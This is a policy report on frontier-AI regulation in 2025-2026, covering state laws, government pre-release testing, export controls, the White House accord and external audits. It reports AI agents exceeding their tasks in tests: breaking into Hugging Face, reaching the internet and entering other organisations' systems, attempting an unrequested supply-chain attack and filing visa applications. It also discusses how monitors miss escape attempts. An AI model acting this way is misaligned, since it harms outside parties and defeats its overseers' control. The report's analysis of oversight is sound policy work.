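*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest study of how to carry out SB 53, written for the Carnegie Endowment and released on 10 November. Some contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the incident reports.

SB 53 has been described as a response to a dilemma. If governments act before they understand the risks, they may lock in bad rules, but waiting for good evidence could leave people unprotected. The law is meant to produce that evidence, so its value depends on what the state receives and whether anyone can check it.

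Singer and colleagues think three early choices will shape the system for years: which companies the law covers, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how officials sort information about incidents. The right level of detail is hard to set because a vague framework gives inspectors nothing to check, while a very detailed one may be out of date within months.

The study also names three weaknesses. California needs more people and organisations able to evaluate models, needs enough information about serious incidents, and must prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research and each generation of models builds the next. The last was already pressing, as Anthropic stated on the day the study appeared that it had met its own threshold for automated research. Under SB 53, the state learns about such work mainly from the company's summaries of its own risk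 assessments.

### Newsom returns to the ideas he vetoed

In September 2026 Newsom signed two more laws. SB 813 sets up a system for certifying independent organisations that check AI models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Neither law requires frontier developers to hire these organisations or auditors. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued on 18 September, the Governor of California gave officials until May 2027 to publish the criteria for the verification organisations. He also asked for advice on placing verifiers inside companies, requiring a "kill switch" and widening the definition of a reportable incident. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, pointed out that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had rejected two years earlier.

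The advice arrived in November and went further than SB 1047 on several points. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set minimum standards itself and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit recursive self-improvement. One of the four outside advisers was Gillian Hadfield, whose 2023 proposal for private regulators resembles SB 813's verification organisations.

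The legislature still has to act on these recommendations. On 7 December Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the bill would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow California's model, with published frameworks and incident reports. Each state has made one notable addition.

| Law | Signed | In force from | Incident reports | Independent audits |
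|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Within 15 days | Not required |
| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | Within 72 hours | Not required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027 | Required, with California's definition of an incident | Every year from 2028 |

New York has restored the three-day reporting deadline in SB 1047. That is short enough for officials to warn other possible victims, whereas after 15 days an attack may be long over. The Hugging Face attack lasted about two and a half days. But all three states define a critical safety incident identically, as Arnold and Llerena note, so New York's shorter deadline does not apply to events that fall outside California's definition.

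New York has also opened a register of large developers, and fines there reach $1 million for a first violation, according to the trade publication The Paypers.

Illinois's audits make a bigger difference. The law firm Morrison Foerster described SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. California's legislators dropped the audits planned for 2030 from their own law. Illinois's begin two years before that date, though a company with an undemanding framework can still pass them.

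Some state laws also limit how officials can share what companies disclose about their internal use of models, and Arnold and Llerena criticise these limits. A report about an unreleased model could matter a great deal to national security officials, but it would do little good if it stayed within a state agency in Illinois.

After the Hugging Face breach, New York assemblymember Alex Bores, Illinois representative Daniel Didech and Wiener called on leading AI companies to form an industry-wide safety pact (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). Wiener and Bores, who had each written their state's frontier AI law, were now asking companies to voluntarily do more than those laws required.

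### Washington's attempts to override the states

Some federal politicians have tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In September the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecoms, opened an inquiry suggesting it might use its own powers to override such laws. California Attorney General Bonta and 23 other attorneys general objected in a joint letter, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

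President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month, and Illinois followed in July.

Supporters of a single national rule usually argue that a developer sells the same model in every state and shouldn't have to follow up to fifty different sets of rules. They also worry that the cost of compliance would slow American companies competing with China. Some people who want strict regulation prefer federal rules too. Ro Khanna, a member of Congress who opposed SB 1047, still thinks "the better way to regulate it is at the federal level" and has called for a national AI safety institute. Arnold and Llerena, who want stronger reporting laws, accept that states often lack the expertise,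 money and political legitimacy to handle threats to national security.

The states reply that Congress hasn't written a national rule to replace theirs. Bonta warned against giving Congress sole authority because of its record of gridlock on data protection and AI, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. Overriding the state laws without passing a federal one would leave no American law written specifically for frontier developers.

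The complaint about fifty sets of rules is also weak for frontier models so far, because only three states have frontier AI laws, the definitions in them largely match, and the laws apply to a handful of rich companies. The complaint could become stronger if California adopts its own safety standards and shutdown powers while Illinois builds a separate system of audits.

If Congress copied SB 53 and barred states from going further, Illinois would lose its audit requirement and California could not adopt the measures Newsom's advisers recommended. A federal law could instead set a minimum and let states add to it, but companies would still face different rules in different states.

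SB 53 already allows a partial compromise. California's emergency office may recognise federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as its own, according to the text of the law published by Counsel Stack. A developer could then meet its California reporting duty by following the federal rules.

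## Government testing of models before release

None of the three state laws lets an official examine a model before its release. Two government institutes examine unreleased models by agreement with developers: Britain's AI Security Institute and one within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Neither can force a company to hand over a model, so their access depends on what developers, and lately the White House, will allow.

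### How a government test works

Britain founded the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023, and by February 2024 it was testing unreleased models. Developers cooperate with these tests voluntarily. The institute signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. It was already working with Anthropic and OpenAI. In its first year, it focused on systems likely to match or beat the best available, because these would teach it the most about where the technology was going. It also argued that government testers can judge a model's risks using national security expertise that private evaluators usually can't draw on.

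Testers who have access only to the public product see no more than an ordinary customer does. To find out whether the safeguards would stop a skilled attacker, they need to know how those safeguards work. The AI Security Institute wrote in 2025 that Anthropic and OpenAI had given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

The testers then check what the model can do in areas such as hacking, chemistry and biology, and whether they can get past its safeguards. In the hacking tests, models solve short security puzzles and attempt multi-step attacks on simulated computer networks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of these attacks. In newer tests, the testers look for signs that a model would sabotage safety research. The institute's staff have also attacked AI companies' internal monitoring systems to see what the monitors miss. Small choices in the set-up can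 change the result. For example, models solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power.

No British law sets how long testers get with a model, so the developer decides. Early access gives the developer more time to fix the problems testers find, but the model may still change before release, as GPT-4 did after ARC tested it.

Testers report weaknesses to the developer, which can then fix them. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. The institute also publishes some results, including unflattering ones. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did. A supply-chain attack reaches a target by tampering with software or services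 the target relies on.

The developer alone decides whether to release the model. In November 2026, the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government's safety assessment differs from the company's. Outside testing matters most when the two assessments differ, but at present the company's prevails. The committee wants the government to have legal powers in all these areas.

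### When the institute's own test went wrong

A government tester can also cause harm. During a hacking evaluation that the institute disclosed in August 2026, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations. The testers had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents used it to go beyond their task. The institute later examined why one of the models involved, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack nobody had asked for.

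The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest hacking tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, describes three changes: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring of tests, and a review of how it designs the tests and the environments they run in. After that, it could resume most of its work. For several weeks, while new models were coming out, Britain's main public tester could not run the tests most relevant to a serious cyberattack. The incident also weakens any assumption that governments handle models more safely than their developers do.

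### Britain's plan for best practice

On 12 October the AI Security Institute set out a plan to work with developers on better technical practices. Three weeks earlier, Prime Minister Andy Burnham had committed Britain to work towards standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. The institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices used to manage its risks, and that some risks now appear while a model is still in development. The institute therefore considers new controls for that stage urgent. A test just before release comes too late to prevent an accident during training or earlier testing, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

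The institute says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" and wants to contribute its expertise to an industry-wide effort. The resulting practices could later become the basis for formal technical standards. Starting with voluntary practices makes some sense because developers can find out whether a control is practical before anyone makes it compulsory. The institute also has little choice, since it isn't a regulator and would probably find it harder to get voluntary access if it threatened the companies that provide it. The drawback is that developers can ignore any practice they find expensive.

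The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) that the institute itself sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

### The American institute and its new name

The American body started as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) under President Trump. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name fits Trump's campaign to replace the term "AI" with "SI", short for "Super Intelligence", which Hendrix (2026) discusses in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* The institute still works on ordinary frontier models.

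CAISSI tests models and writes voluntary guidance. In April 2024, it and the British institute agreed to test models together and to share research and access. Later that year, they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST's CAISI wrote with the NSA and CISA, recommends ten practices for companies that train or test AI agents. It covers largely the same topics as the British plan.

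| Stage | What companies should do |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Put technical controls in place; get staff ready to respond |
| Detect | Watch for unexpected activity; check and protect the monitoring systems |
| Respond | Keep and analyse the evidence; shut down unwanted activity |
| Recover | Check and strengthen containment before restarting the agents |
| Report | Work with those affected; notify the government; inform the public |

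The voluntary federal guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take, compromising the operator's rules, controls or security. This is much broader than California's definition of a critical safety incident. The Hugging Face break-in easily fits the federal definition.

### The order of June 2026

The Trump administration came to office opposed to AI regulation and rescinded Biden's requirements for developers. By early May 2026 it was considering giving the government a formal role in vetting new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). White House officials had already briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first, without the power to block them.

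A draft of the executive order gave the government 90 days for its review, while some companies were pushing for about 14, according to New Kerala's *White House to issue an executive order on govt review* (2026), which relayed a CNN report. Trump signed the order on 2 June with a limit of 30 days.

The order is mainly about cybersecurity. It set up a clearinghouse for AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to cooperate on software flaws. It also told officials to write a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release, and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. A legal analysis in Just Security pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing without authority from an existing statute or a new one passed by Congress.

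### Two models withdrawn and a third held back

Ten days later the government forced Anthropic to take two models off the market, Claude Mythos 5 and its less capable public version, Claude Fable 5. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the company an "is-informed letter", which tells an individual company that it needs a licence for specific exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model.

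The letter covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. A company that sells a model online usually doesn't know its users' nationality, so a ban on foreign users can work as a ban on everyone.

The government based the order on its national security powers but did not publish it, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Outsiders therefore couldn't judge whether the danger justified the withdrawal. One suspicion, on the page of Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, was that the administration was punishing Anthropic for trying to restrict how the military could use Claude. What happened to OpenAI two weeks later makes that less convincing as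 a full explanation.

On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the federal government had vetted. The risk consultancy RANE (2026) reported that OpenAI limited the release under pressure from the administration. OpenAI said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default", but considered it the best way to get the models to more people.

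The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement for Anthropic on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, and customers began to regain access the next day. Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. So the government used export controls to get new safeguards on a finished product, which neither testing institute can do.

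### A finished framework that nobody published

Meanwhile, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, sent a draft of the voluntary framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The three companies jointly submitted edits, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider.

On Monday 3 August the White House said it had completed the framework by its deadline at the start of the month. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House would not reveal what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Axios confirmed that the three developers had given feedback on a draft. The next day officials went through the framework with a larger group, including Meta and Nvidia. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026).

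Most public information about the framework comes from people briefed on these meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, which lasts up to 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment, few employees can use it, and detailed logs record who does. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, not just CAISSI. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the ones they plan to release, which avoids the problem ARC had with GPT-4 but leaves less time to correct a serious flaw.

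The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. The British institute found in 2026 that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. If that gap holds, a review that keeps a dangerous ability out of a closed model's public version gives defenders a few months to repair software before an open model offers something similar.

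### Is this licensing?

Several critics think the United States now effectively has a licensing system. An author at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, predicted this when Trump signed the order, and concluded in *What Should Be Done* (26 June 2026) that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 had proved him right. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, saw the delay to GPT-5.6 as evidence that the government had not simply singled out Anthropic. After the August meeting, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework "voluntary" in name only.

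However the order is worded, a company that has just seen the government shut down a rival's best product will think hard before refusing a request to delay its own. The government can therefore get the effect of a licence requirement without formally creating one.

Critics' occasional description of this as licensing without a statute is only partly right, because export controls have a statutory basis. The Commerce Department used them explicitly, though not publicly, against Anthropic. The legal doubt is whether they suit this purpose, and Mayer Brown called it unprecedented to extend them to AI models and customers' access to those models. The critics' description fits OpenAI's case better, since the company appears to have acted on a request. Pressure that a company has chosen to accept is much harder to challenge in court than an order.

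Some evidence also weighs against the licensing argument. The order rules out mandatory licensing, the controls on Anthropic lasted less than three weeks, and the framework doesn't cover open models. It is also not publicly known what happens to a company that declines a review. "De facto licensing" describes what happened in June 2026 well, but it is less certain that it describes the framework.

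People who favour strong regulation had their own reasons to dislike it. Transformer called the result the worst version of licensing, "arbitrary" and imposed after the fact. A proper licensing system has published criteria, so a developer can learn what it must do before spending heavily on a model. Anthropic itself had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

Others think the government now has too much power over developers. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that officials can demand concessions when a company needs the government's approval to earn revenue. Officials might first demand reasonable safety measures and later use the same power to restrict speech. RANE's analysts worried more about competition, since delays at home could help Chinese companies sell their models abroad.

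### What the secrecy protects and what it costs

The administration has good reasons to keep some of this secret. If a company knew the exact questions in a test of hacking ability, it could train its model to do badly on them. A foreign government could learn which attacks American officials fear most. Developers also need to know that their unreleased models won't leak.

But the order already deals with the most sensitive material separately, by classifying the process for measuring models' hacking abilities and the threshold at which a model falls under the review. It does not classify the framework. According to Axios, the framework is supposed to contain rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, and cover which "trusted partners" get early access to models. The government could publish most of that without helping an attacker. A White House official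 told Axios that the administration would not "broadcast" information to everyone just because it was unclassified. In that statement, the official asserted a right to keep the framework private but gave no reason for doing so.

Smaller developers are at a disadvantage. Fortune reported that much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered, where the thresholds lay or who the trusted partners were. Many companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside the framework, but a company that is catching up with the leaders can't plan for a rule it hasn't read. Three of its largest competitors have read the rule and suggested changes.

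The secrecy makes it hard for the public to detect regulatory capture. Developers also had privileged access to the drafters of the EU's code of practice, but the Commission published each draft, so campaigners could trace changes to specific requests. Outsiders can't do this with the American process. The strict handling rules that leaked would suit developers, but they are weak evidence of capture because the order itself called for such protections. Outsiders also can't tell whether officials treat all companies alike, which matters more after a month in which officials intervened case by case.

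Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. The White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with the British institute until American authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A senior American official explained that "they're American companies" and said the same policy applied to every new frontier model. If the report is right, the British testers lost their chance to find flaws in these models before the public could use them, though the United States may reasonably want to check a model for national security risks before foreign officials see it.

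## The White House accord of September 2026 and its outside auditors

On 29 September 2026, a week after those releases, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It covers how developers should check their own safety controls. Trump posted the full text online, whereas the government's testing framework is not public. Among other things, the companies promised to have an independent outsider audit their controls.

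### What led to the accord

In July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents. By September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test and entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

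Developers were also publicly calling for a slower pace. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as the loudest of them. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the White House met with the companies to address Americans' fears about AI. On the day of the signing, the New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

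A federal law was unlikely. Trump opposed one, Congress was deadlocked, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said technical progress had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete.

### Who wrote it

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the accord. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the week before the signing, where Zuckerberg sat next to Johnson. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and circulated a draft before the White House lunch where the companies agreed to it. Huang and administration officials helped shape the text, according to two people cited in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

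This account relies on anonymous sources, and Meta declined to comment. But Semafor and Politico both reported it, and Politico cited five people familiar with the meeting.

The accord is therefore a case of co-design in which a developer wrote the draft and officials suggested changes. Meta had refused to sign the EU's code of practice and got a D+ in the 2026 AI Safety Index, so it had an obvious reason to write a text it could easily comply with. But a draft from Anthropic might not have won over Meta, or a president who had spent the month attacking talk of AI doom.

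### What the companies promised

The text has fewer than 400 words, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
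- **A dedicated team.** Staff check that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the controls work as intended.
- **An independent board committee.** Directors oversee the staff and auditors, receive their reports and make sure that the company fixes problems.

Listed companies handle their accounts in much the same way, with financial controls, internal auditors, an outside accounting firm and an audit committee of the board. The arrangement suits the problem the New York Times described because, if staff can report to a board committee, the committee can act on warnings that executives ignore.

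The promises have a large gap, though. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the auditor's task as judging whether controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. If it designs a monitor to catch only the crudest break-outs, and the monitor does so, the auditor can truthfully report that the control works. None of the four commitments includes a capability threshold or specifies when a company must hold back a model.

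Several of the accord's practices were already in place at companies that signed it. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, noted that the leading labs already had controls of this kind, and that these sometimes fail, as the Hugging Face breach showed. Anthropic already had an outside reviewer check once a year whether it followed its own procedures. xAI would have to change more to follow the accord, since the AI Safety Index's reviewers had found no link between its danger thresholds and its release decisions.

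The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set shared standards and best practices. They accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the four steps into law over time.

### Who signed and who stayed out

The signatories were Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Amodei, Meta's Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk and Nvidia's Huang. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were at the lunch.

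Both companies had signed the White House commitments of 2023 but did not sign the 2026 accord. They develop their own models and rent out much of the computing power that other developers use. xAI, which had not signed in 2023, signed the accord. No European or Chinese developer did.

### What "morally binding" means

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The accord has no penalties, and the signatories announced no way to enforce it. Trump told reporters that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with people who use AI for harm. Duball noticed that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that takes companies to court for deceiving consumers.

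That omission matters because consumer protection law is probably the easiest way to give the accord legal force. A company that falsely tells the public it has an independent auditor may be misleading its customers. California's attorney general is already suing OpenAI over its public statements about safeguards, under a law much older than frontier models. A state could try suing over a broken promise from the accord in a similar way, though no court has yet ruled on one.

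Trump also said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". By October, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was leading a government task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its first action came after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force told labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Anthropic had been forced to withdraw its models in June, so companies had reason to take the warning seriously, whatever its legal basis.

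### The deadlines agreed in December

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. The White House then published the deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, set out:

| What each company will do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
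| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Say how and when it will introduce technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors to check that it is keeping to the accord | End of January 2027 |

These dates make the accord much easier to check, because on 1 January a journalist can ask six companies to name their auditors. But a company can meet the deadline by signing a contract, since the accord sets no date for an auditor to start or finish an audit. The promise about the board is weaker still, because the companies only "will aim to" hold the meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

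The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have any standards for the auditors to check. The standards are "internal", so six companies may each set a different minimum, and outsiders would learn little from a favourable audit of one company about how it compares with the others.

Nobody has promised to publish the audit results. Under the accord, auditors report to the board committee, so a company could withhold a damning report from the public without breaking any promise.

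### What an external auditor examines

In an external audit, an outside body checks whether a developer does what its safety framework, the law or some other standard requires. The tests that Britain's AI Security Institute runs mainly show what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. An auditor also examines the company's conduct, including who saw a warning, what they did about it, and whether staff follow the written procedure on a busy day.

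Suppose a company claims that its monitors catch any AI agent that tries to leave a test environment. An auditor would first establish what counts as an attempt and how quickly staff must respond. They would then read the records of past alerts and stage some harmless attempts to see whether the alarm goes off and anybody responds. They would also have the harder task of looking for attempts that the monitors missed. If one agent run in 1,000 contains a missed attempt, an auditor who examines 300 runs chosen at random has only about a 26% chance of finding one. For a 95% chance, they would need to examine about 3,000 runs. If the company chooses which runs the auditor sees, the auditor may never find a missed attempt.

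The value of an audit, like that of a government test, depends heavily on access. Auditors can measure how much difference a model's safeguards make if they have a version without them. To judge the company's conduct, they need internal documents, logs and private conversations with staff, and they need to choose for themselves which samples to review.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, is the most developed proposal for such audits. Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI. Under the paper's definition, outside auditors with deep and secure access to non-public information verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine not just released products but also models that a company uses only internally, its security, and how it makes safety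 decisions. The Hugging Face breach happened during internal testing, so an audit confined to released products could have missed the problem.

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit should give its readers. At the lowest level, auditors spend limited time on a particular system. At the highest, they verify the company's claims continuously, with methods that would work even if the company were trying to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The higher levels still need technical work.

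Accountants make a similar distinction. They state after a full audit that in their opinion the accounts are fair, but after a cheaper review they state only that they noticed nothing wrong. A hurried reader can easily confuse the two statements, and the accord doesn't specify which kind a company should get.

### Who may call themselves an auditor

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' cybersecurity and AI controls. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece for Fortune, Desai (2026) calls the accord "an encouraging development" but says it has a critical gap because it does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. The gap is real, though Desai has a commercial interest in pointing it out, since Schellman sells accredited AI audits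 and would benefit from a rule that auditors need accreditation.

Few people have all the skills an AI audit requires. AI evaluation specialists know how models behave and how attackers get past safeguards, while professional auditors know how to test a company's procedures and weigh documents. Desai thinks neither background is enough for every part of the audit, which suggests that companies will need mixed teams.

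Private standards exist for parts of the work. The start-up AIUC wrote one for AI safety audits with input from several AI companies and more than 250 executives from large firms. It now offers a joint product with the American accountants' professional body that combines an established examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

No public body yet accredits auditors of frontier developers. California hasn't published its criteria for verification organisations, Illinois's compulsory audits don't start until 2028, and the industry is still planning an authority that would certify auditors. The auditors that companies hire by the end of December will start work before any of these is ready.

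### How auditors lose their independence

The company normally pays for its own audit. An auditor that wants the contract again next year has a reason to be lenient, and a company that dislikes its auditor's conclusions can look for another auditor.

The best-known failure of outside auditing is Arthur Andersen's audit of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. In the year before the collapse, Andersen earned more from Enron for consulting and other services than for the audit. Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors of listed companies from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, making independent board committees responsible for hiring auditors, and creating an oversight board to inspect auditors' work. The accord includes the board committee, but it doesn't ban consulting or create a body to inspect the auditors.

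AI developers could easily repeat the consulting problem, because the few people who understand these controls well are the obvious choice to help design them. Desai warns that a firm deserves scrutiny when it judges controls it helped build.

A developer can also restrict the scope of an audit. If the auditor agrees to examine only certain systems, its report may be entirely true and still miss the main danger. METR and Redwood Research accepted such limits when they investigated the Hugging Face breach, but the limits were public, so readers could take them into account. Desai wants every audit report to state its scope and limitations.

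Companies also have influence over auditors they don't pay, because they control access to their models. A developer embarrassed by an evaluation may deny the evaluator access to its next model, and evaluators can do little work without models to test. The EU's code of practice partly addresses this by forbidding retaliation against evaluators who follow the rules, but the accord contains no such protection.

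Some of these problems have fairly simple solutions. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a third party could assign the auditors. Auditors could disclose their other business with a company before auditing it, as Desai recommends, and have a second firm review the quality of their work. The six companies could adopt these measures at one of their regular meetings, without waiting for a law.

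### METR's review of Anthropic

METR, which grew out of the ARC team that tested GPT-4 in 2023, published a review on 20 October that gives some idea of what a capable outsider can find. The review examined the part of Anthropic's Risk Report on misalignment in high-stakes settings, where the company argued that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026.

METR could see examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but it disagreed with much of the reasoning and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic had relied partly on its alignment tests, training methods and other defences, while METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm.

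If good training and strong monitoring keep the risk low, the same methods may also protect people from the next model. But if the risk is low only because the models are too weak, it stops being reassuring once they improve, and Anthropic has released a more capable model since July.

The withheld examples led METR to conclude that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, since details of what a monitor misses can help people evade it. But the omission made the company look safer than it was, and readers of the public version could not have noticed. This is the strongest argument for giving auditors deep access. It also shows a risk in the accord, because the public would not have learned of METR's conclusion if METR had reported only to a board committee.

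The public still has to rely on METR's description of the examples. METR also said it was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk, which greatly reduces the value of its agreement with Anthropic. As a hypothetical example, suppose a reader initially puts the chance of high risk at 20%, and a reviewer would report "low" 90% of the time when the risk is low but also 70% of the time when it is high. After a "low" verdict, the reader should still put the chance of high risk at about 16%. Auditors should therefore publish how likely they were to find a problem, as well as whether they found one.

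In one respect, METR did less than the accord expects of an auditor, because it reviewed a company's written argument rather than checking whether the controls worked. But its review was more informative than a certificate that the controls were "operating as intended", because METR also asked whether they were good enough.

### Is the accord a good start?

Supporters can point to the accord's speed. Zuckerberg's idea became a signed text in about a week, and the companies are due to hire auditors about three months after signing. The EU's code of practice took more than nine months to draft. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves questions open. Trump's adviser David Sacks went further,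 according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), and declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

Meta's Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Amodei both called the accord "a start", and Amodei added that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

Amodei wants frontier development to slow down, Musk runs a company with an F for safety, and Zuckerberg rejected the European code. Getting all three to accept outside auditors in principle is also an achievement, because a company that has publicly agreed to audits will find it harder to argue later that they are unworkable. But the accord probably gained so many signatures so quickly because its single page lets each company decide what to check and whom to pay for checking it, which is also its main weakness.

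Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, thinks voluntary measures cannot work. He told NPR that the only way to reduce the harm is through legal liability, regulation and an end to the race that drives developers to make unsafe decisions. The record of earlier pledges only partly supports him. Companies weakened some promises, but legislators turned others into law, and the accord's four steps are specific enough for a legislature to copy.

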